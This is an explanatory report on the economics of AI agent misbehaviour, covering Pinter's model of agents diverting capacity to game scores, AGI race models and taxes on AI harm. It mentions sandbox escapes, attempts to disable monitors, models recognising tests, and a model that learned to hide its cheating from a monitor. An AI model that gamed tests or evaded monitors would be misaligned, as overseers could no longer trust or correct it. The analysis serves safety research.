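Researchers will have to count near misses, such as sandbox escapes and attempts to disable a monitor, and check whether they are associated with worse incidents. The counts are useful only if researchers also know how many opportunities there were for near misses. Anthropic found some unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 affected completions in a billion.

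Developers could also measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. For each severe-failure test, they could suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and publish the results with and without suppression. Suppression might have side effects, so they would also need to check the results against the model's behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has started to do.

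The most convincing evidence would come from testing predictions. Before each release, a developer would publish the model's everyday reliability scores, its capability score and a forecast of its severe incidents per million hours of use. An outside body would then count the incidents. After enough releases by several companies, researchers could check whether, among models of similar capability, the more reliable ones had caused fewer severe incidents. They would have to treat results from the same model as correlated, because every copy has the same flaws, so a million safe hours from one model would be much weaker evidence than a million spread over fifty models.

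## Whether competition and prices close the gap

A firm whose AI agents waste its computing power loses money, so it has an incentive to get better ones. Economists have begun to model how strong that incentive is when some of the damage falls on other people. In a model by Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, market prices restrain misbehaving agents, but the restraint weakens as the risk of a disaster grows.

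The economy in his model consists of many identical firms. Each owner gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The owner then hires workers to go with whatever useful capacity is left. Finally, a common loss may destroy the same share of every firm's output, and the chance of this grows with the total capacity that agents divert. (Pinter cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of one firm's agents hurting another firm.)

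The agent values its firm's profit, but also its own score on the unauthorised task. If it diverts anything, it keeps going until one more unit of capacity is worth the same to it in either use:

m(X)Π_a = ψ/(b0 + b)

- b is the capacity the agent diverts. Whatever it doesn't divert, a, goes to useful work.
- X is the total capacity diverted by all firms' agents.
- m(X) is the share of its profit that a firm expects to keep, given the risk of a common loss. It falls as X rises.
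- Π_a is the extra profit, before any common loss, from one more unit of useful capacity.
- ψ (psi) is the weight the agent puts on its score.
- b0 controls how quickly the score stops improving. If b0 is small, the first bit of diversion adds much more to the score than later bits do.

The left side is the profit the agent gives up by diverting one more unit, and the right side is what it gains in score. In one of Pinter's examples, each agent has one unit of capacity, ψ is 0.023 and b0 is 0.1. If nobody diverts any capacity, useful work is worth 0.20 per unit, while the first small amount diverted is worth 0.023/0.1, or 0.23 per unit. The agent therefore diverts some capacity, and with no risk of a common loss it would stop at about 1.4%, where both sides equal 0.202.

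### How prices restrain agents, and how risk undoes it

Diverting AI capacity gets more expensive as agents divert more of it, because useful AI becomes scarcer. Firms with less useful AI need fewer workers, so wages fall, and cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. If agents in the example diverted half of all capacity, one more unit of useful capacity would be worth 74% more than if they diverted none.

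This restraint does little for the owners or the workers, because output, profits and wages all fall. It also works only on an agent that values profit, since one that valued only its score would ignore prices. Pinter suggests that an agent might value profit because its firm's revenue pays for its computing power.

The risk of a common loss, by contrast, increases diversion. A disaster would cut the firm's income but not the score the agent had already earned, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive by comparison. In the example, this raises diversion from 1.4% to about 3%. If a disaster reduced the score as much as income, the extra diversion would disappear, although the disaster could still happen.

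The same firms with the same agents can also reach a much worse outcome. These figures follow from Pinter's example, in which a common loss destroys 99% of output.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 99% |
| Share of profit a firm expects to keep | 86% | 2% |
| Value of one more unit of useful capacity, before any loss | 0.2 | 1.0 |
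| Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |

In the high-diversion outcome, useful work is worth five times as much, but firms expect to keep almost none of the proceeds. Agents that expect a disaster have little reason to do useful work, and their diversion then makes the disaster nearly certain. (There is also an equilibrium with 35% diverted, but it is unstable, because small errors in what agents expect would grow.)

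An agent can want a high score and still not cheat. If ψ is no more than 0.020, an outcome with no diversion exists, because useful work is worth more than the first unit of cheating. But if ψ exceeds about 0.0167, there is also an outcome in which agents divert more than two thirds of their capacity. Above 0.0272, only the high-diversion outcome exists. Good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of how close such an economy was to a shift to high diversion. Pinter doesn't model how an economy would move from one outcome to the other.

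His model assumes that the same diversion that costs an owner money also raises the chance of a disaster, so an owner who reduces it for selfish reasons always makes everyone safer. BP wrongly assumed a similar link between everyday injuries and explosions. If disasters instead come from a different kind of misbehaviour, prices could restrain diversion without making disasters any less likely.

### Three effects that investors ignore

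Even with that link, firms in the basic model buy too much AI capacity. An investor considers how its own agent will behave and its own exposure to a common loss. But each firm is tiny, so it treats wages and the chance of a disaster as fixed, even though both change when all firms expand together.

More useful AI makes firms want more workers, which raises wages. Higher wages make useful AI less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any single owner expected. A wage rise is normally only a transfer from owners to workers, like the translator's lost fees in the earlier example, but here it also has a real cost because it changes what agents do.

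Extra diversion also makes a disaster more likely. The higher risk has two effects: it leads agents everywhere to divert still more, and it makes people more likely to suffer the disaster itself. Along with the wage effect, these make the last unit of capacity worth less to society than to its buyer. In Pinter's illustration, that unit costs 0.200 and benefits its owner by 0.200 but society by only 0.141, and people would be best off with about 14% less capacity. The wage effect vanishes if owners have to hire workers before their agents decide what to do, but the two effects of risk remain, so firms still overinvest.

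Larger decision-makers might ignore less of the harm they cause to others. Pinter also considers a single AI controller that allocates capacity for many firms. The controller accounts for the danger that diversion poses to all its clients, which encourages useful work. But it also accounts for the fact that diversion lowers the wages they pay, which encourages diversion. Either effect can be stronger, so it isn't clear whether a few dominant AI providers would be safer than many small ones.

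A disaster can reduce diversion and risk, but only temporarily. In a multi-period version of the model, a loss of 20% of income leaves households with less to invest. AI capacity falls by 20%, useful capacity becomes scarcer and more valuable, and the chance of another loss drops from 4.88% to 2.97%. As households save and rebuild, diversion and risk rise again.

### When more capacity makes people safer

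Adding a second industry can reverse the result. Suppose people want software combined with devices, and both industries use AI agents. When device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices. This makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so software agents have more reason to do useful work.

In Pinter's numerical example, software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%. An extra unit of capacity for software raises total diversion by 0.634 units, while an extra unit for devices lowers it by 0.021 because it reduces diversion in software by more than it adds in devices. Device makers don't count this benefit to the software industry, so they invest too little.

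Welfare can improve without this fall in diversion. Pinter tried 27 combinations of the weights that agents put on their scores. A small expansion of the device industry made people better off in 25 of them, but it reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11, the gain from better prices was larger than the harm from the extra risk.

The exception depends on customers needing both products. If they can easily replace software with devices, the price of software hardly rises when devices become plentiful, and higher wages make software agents divert more. The exception then disappears, and a small cut in capacity in an industry whose agents divert makes people better off, as in the one-industry model. I doubt anyone could say with confidence which real industries correspond to devices in the model.

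### Paying for verification

Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which lowers ψ by making it harder for agents to earn a score dishonestly.

Owners can buy too much verification. Each owner judges the benefit at today's wages, but wages rise when every firm verifies more, which undoes part of the benefit. If there were no risk of a common loss, people would be slightly better off if all firms cut their verification a little. With that risk, extra verification also makes a disaster less likely, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect.

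The result is clearer if firms pay for the verification by buying less capacity. In the numerical example, each firm chooses about 1.20 units of capacity and enough verification to cut ψ by 56%, but its agents still divert 0.44 units. If all firms give up 0.05 units of capacity and spend the money on verification instead, then before any change in risk, useful work stays about the same and the whole cut comes out of diversion. The risk of a disaster then falls, which encourages agents to do a little more useful work.

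This also holds in the two-industry model, even for an industry whose expansion would make people safer. The result applies to small changes and requires verification that actually reduces the agent's tendency to cheat. In experiments by Bowen Baker and colleagues, training a model hard against a monitor taught it to hide its cheating. An owner who paid for that kind of verification would get diversion that was harder to detect instead of less diversion.

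### Parameter values from language models

Nobody has measured ψ or the chance of a common loss. To get some idea of plausible values, Pinter asked four language models, Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, for three assessments each. The assessments concerned a hypothetical British economy with 10,000 identical software firms, each using a coding agent for 1,000 hours over one year. He asked how much capacity the agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss of at least 5% of output would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income people would keep after such a loss.

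| | Range of the twelve central answers |
|---|---|
| Diversion without common risk | 1% to 6.5% |
| Chance of a common loss at 10% diversion | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Income kept after a common loss | 80% to 90% |

With these values, the model has only one outcome, in which agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The expected cost of common losses is between 0.01% and 0.24% of output a year. On these figures, common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, and the economy is far from the bad outcome.

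The low diversion is mostly an assumption, though, since the language models supplied it. The economic model adds the result that risk wouldn't make diversion much worse. Claude and GPT gave estimates of around 1–2%, while Gemini and Grok gave 4–6.5%. Some respondents took diversion to mean gaming tests inside a firm, and others took it to mean actions that affected shared systems. Pinter couldn't verify which versions of the models had answered. He also held the agents' abilities fixed for the year, which is a generous assumption at present.

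In two pessimistic scenarios, out of 36 that the respondents described, the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. Pinter could produce an economy with several possible outcomes, including one where agents divert 28% of capacity, by combining values from within the ranges that one GPT response gave. No respondent proposed that combination, and nobody knows how likely it is. A survey of language models can make a theory's assumptions explicit, but it isn't evidence about how AI agents behave.

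### When developers race

Pinter's firms don't choose between rival AI developers. He notes that if they could, the option to switch to a model that diverts less might be another source of discipline. This would help with failures that customers notice. But developers also compete to be first, which can work against safety.

In most industries, customers, liability law and regulation push companies to make their products safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, argues that these pressures work less well for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, the harm often falls on someone else, and regulators may know too little to write good rules. If being first is also valuable, each company gains by moving some effort from safety to speed. Its rivals do the same, and they all end up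 in roughly the same positions in the race with more dangerous products.

Companies would rather avoid both price wars and races to cut safety, but customers gain from a price war, while a race to cut safety hurts the public as well. Askell and colleagues think drug companies don't race to cut safety because regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for more of the harm they cause, which in this report's notation means their λ is higher.

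The argument depends on the assumption that coming first brings a lasting advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that this may be false, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Even if it is true, companies can sometimes cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. They are more likely to do so if they trust each other, if all of them gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot from a reckless race, and if a company that keeps its word loses little when another cheats.

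Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, describe firms that each divide limited resources between reaching AGI first and making it safe. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

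A much simpler invented race shows how this can happen. All firms have equal budgets, and each chooses its best split between speed and safety given what the others do. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed. The chance that the winner's system causes a disaster is the share of its budget that the winner spent on speed. A safe win is worth $100 billion to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm $100 billion.

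| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of budget spent on speed | 20% | 29% |
| Chance of a disaster | 20% | 29% |
| Each firm's expected result | +$20 billion | −$14 billion |
| Expected result for a firm that quits alone | −$20 billion | −$29 billion |

With five firms, everyone would be better off if nobody raced, but a firm that quits alone does even worse than if it kept racing. This result assumes that money spent on speed can't also pay for safety. If the same research improved both, as supporters of a negative alignment tax hope, competition would do less damage.

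The size of the disaster still matters to these firms. If it cost each of them $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, two firms would cut their spending on speed from 20% to about 4%. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a different kind of race the size of the disaster wouldn't matter at all.

His racers are two countries or companies deciding when to deploy AGI. Write V for the value of AGI, p for the chance that it turns out safe, I for the cost of deploying it, and S for the share of the benefits that goes to whoever comes second. Z is the loss that a disaster would inflict on each racer. Then:

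Leader's payoff = (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)Z − I

Follower's payoff = SpV − (1 − p)Z

A racer deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)Z, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out however large Z is. The racer therefore deploys once V, the value of safe AGI, is greater than I/((1 − 2S)p), where I is the cost of deployment, p is the probability that AGI is safe, and S is the follower's share of the value. If deployment costs $100 billion, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing, the racer deploys once V is greater than $125 billion.

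| How much AGI must be worth for a racer to deploy | If a disaster costs each racer $10 trillion | If it costs each racer $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| To beat its rival | $0.125 trillion | $0.125 trillion |
| To expect a gain for itself | $2.6 trillion | $25.1 trillion |
| To expect a gain for both racers combined | $5.1 trillion | $50.1 trillion |

Tan calls the gap between the first two rows the suicide region, where a racer deploys even though it expects a net loss. A worse disaster makes the region larger. The last row is his standard for society, but it counts only the two racers. If the disaster would also hurt billions of people in other countries, AGI would have to be worth far more to justify deploying it.

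This argument depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous system if this racer waits. If both could wait, Z would matter a great deal. Tan cites earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon on the choice before a race has started, which finds that the racers can keep to a safe pace if the cost of misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country can't treat its rival's speed as fixed.

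The assumption that the winner takes everything also looks too strong for today's market, where customers switch between several developers' models and the second-best company can still sell a lot. It might become true if a system could improve itself very fast.

A racer that considers itself safer than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI is 5 percentage points more likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost it $10 trillion, getting there first is worth an extra $500 billion. That is five times the cost of deployment in the example, so it would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. The founders of several leading AI companies started with roughly this idea. If each is wrong about being the safest, their concern about disaster speeds up the race.

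### Charging firms for the harm

If competition won't make firms count external harm, a government could tax them for it. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed such taxes in 1920. The ideal rate equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. If a firm already pays a share λ of the harm H through damages and lost business, the tax would be the remaining (1 − λ)H.

In the earlier example, a company chose between a careful, a pushy and a courteous coding agent while bearing only 20% of the harm (λ = 0.2). If it had to pay the other 80% as a tax, its own result for each agent would match society's, so it would gain by buying the courteous agent and lose by buying the pushy one.

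To charge such a tax, however, someone has to measure how many websites each agent crashes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* therefore considers taxing things that are easier to measure, such as electricity, computing power, tokens and profits. Each tax would affect firms' incentives differently. A tax on electricity encourages efficient data centres, while a tax on profits raises money but doesn't encourage any particular precaution.

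A tax on tokens would reduce the volume effect, because firms would run fewer tasks. But it wouldn't encourage them to choose a safer agent, and might discourage it. The company with ten programmers spent $60,000 on inference with its ordinary agent and $63,000 with the better-aligned one. A 50% tax would add $30,000 to the first bill and $31,500 to the second. The extra $1,500 is small, but it favours the agent that checks its work less. A government could offset this with a credit for systems that pass safety tests, as long as developers couldn't train their models just to pass.

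Pinter works out what a charge on AI capacity would do in his two-industry example. The government charges firms for each unit they install and returns the money equally to households. The table gives the effect of a very small charge, per unit of the charge.

| Who pays | Change in total diversion | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Software firms | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Device makers | +0.024 | −0.007 |
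| Both | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A charge on devices alone hurts because it shrinks the industry whose products keep software agents at work. Charging both industries still helps, because the gain from less software capacity exceeds the loss from less device capacity. A small charge on both raised welfare in all 27 variations tested, so it seems the safer choice for a government that doesn't know which industry is which. The benefit is modest, since a charge equal to 10% of the average cost of installing one more unit would be worth as much to people as a 0.047% rise in consumption.

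Setting the tax rates requires knowing how dangerous diverted capacity is in each sector, as well as how much is diverted. If a diverted unit of device capacity is ten times as dangerous as a diverted unit of software capacity, a small expansion of devices reduces total diversion but makes a disaster slightly more likely. Pinter warns that real sector-specific taxes would require precise measurements that nobody has made.

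Taxing resources can backfire for another reason. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on the size of the market. With few firms, some of the extra resources may go to safety and reduce the risk, so a tax on computing power could increase it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. Private firms might also slow down if a public project put safety first, or if a rival promised to be careful and they believed it.

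A charge could stop Tan's racers too, but only if it fell on the leader alone. He proposes that a developer deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deploys a system that no independent body has certified as safe. Under his formula, the penalty must be twice the loss that a disaster would cause each racer to make the leader as careful as society would want. That is $20 trillion in the smaller example, more than anyone could deposit, though a smaller deposit would still help. The alternative is for the winner to promise the follower a share of the prize, which would have to be about 49% in that example. The winner might well break that promise once it had the power to.

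Taxes can do some good even at the wrong rate, because governments can spend the money on safety. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* argues for spending the revenue on inspectors and audits, since AI regulation is short of money and expertise. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or around $300 billion for the United States, in most of the scenarios it considers, even if future generations count for nothing. But tax revenue doesn't automatically go to victims, so the online grocer would get nothing for its spoiled food unless the law required compensation.

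### If the regulator is wrong

A serious objection to all such charges is that regulators may set them badly. Askell and colleagues point out that a regulator who can't tell how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient, and that poor regulation can discourage innovation or even increase the danger. Companies can also move to another country, and computing is easy to relocate, so a national tax may send both the harm and the tax revenue abroad.

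Taxing AI use too much or too little can cost society a lot. Suppose there are 10 billion potential AI tasks a year, with values to users after running costs spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents, and users pay a fifth of the external harm (λ = 0.2). If the harm is half a cent per task, leaving it untaxed costs society only $0.8 million a year, because few tasks are worth less than the harm they do. If a regulator instead taxes each of these tasks as though the harm were 5 cents, users give up 3.6 billion worthwhile tasks and society loses about $65 million. If the harm actually is 5 cents and there is no tax, society loses $80 million.

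Errors of this size are quite likely for rare disasters. In Pinter's survey, respondents' central estimates of the chance of a common loss at 10% diversion were 2.5% or less, but the pessimistic ends of their ranges ran from 8% to 30%. A regulator would be safer taxing harms it can count, such as attacks on websites, and using direct rules for harms it can only guess at. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* likewise presents taxes as a supplement to other regulation. It suggests that they may be poorly suited to violations of rights such as privacy, since a firm might treat the tax as a fee for continuing the violation.

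Tan thinks it is better to be too strict where extinction is possible, because the gains lost to delay are limited and recoverable, while extinction is neither. This is true of most commercial gains, but a patient who dies waiting for a treatment that AI would have found sooner suffers a loss that can't be recovered. The case for strictness therefore still depends on how likely extinction is and how much the delay reduces that likelihood.
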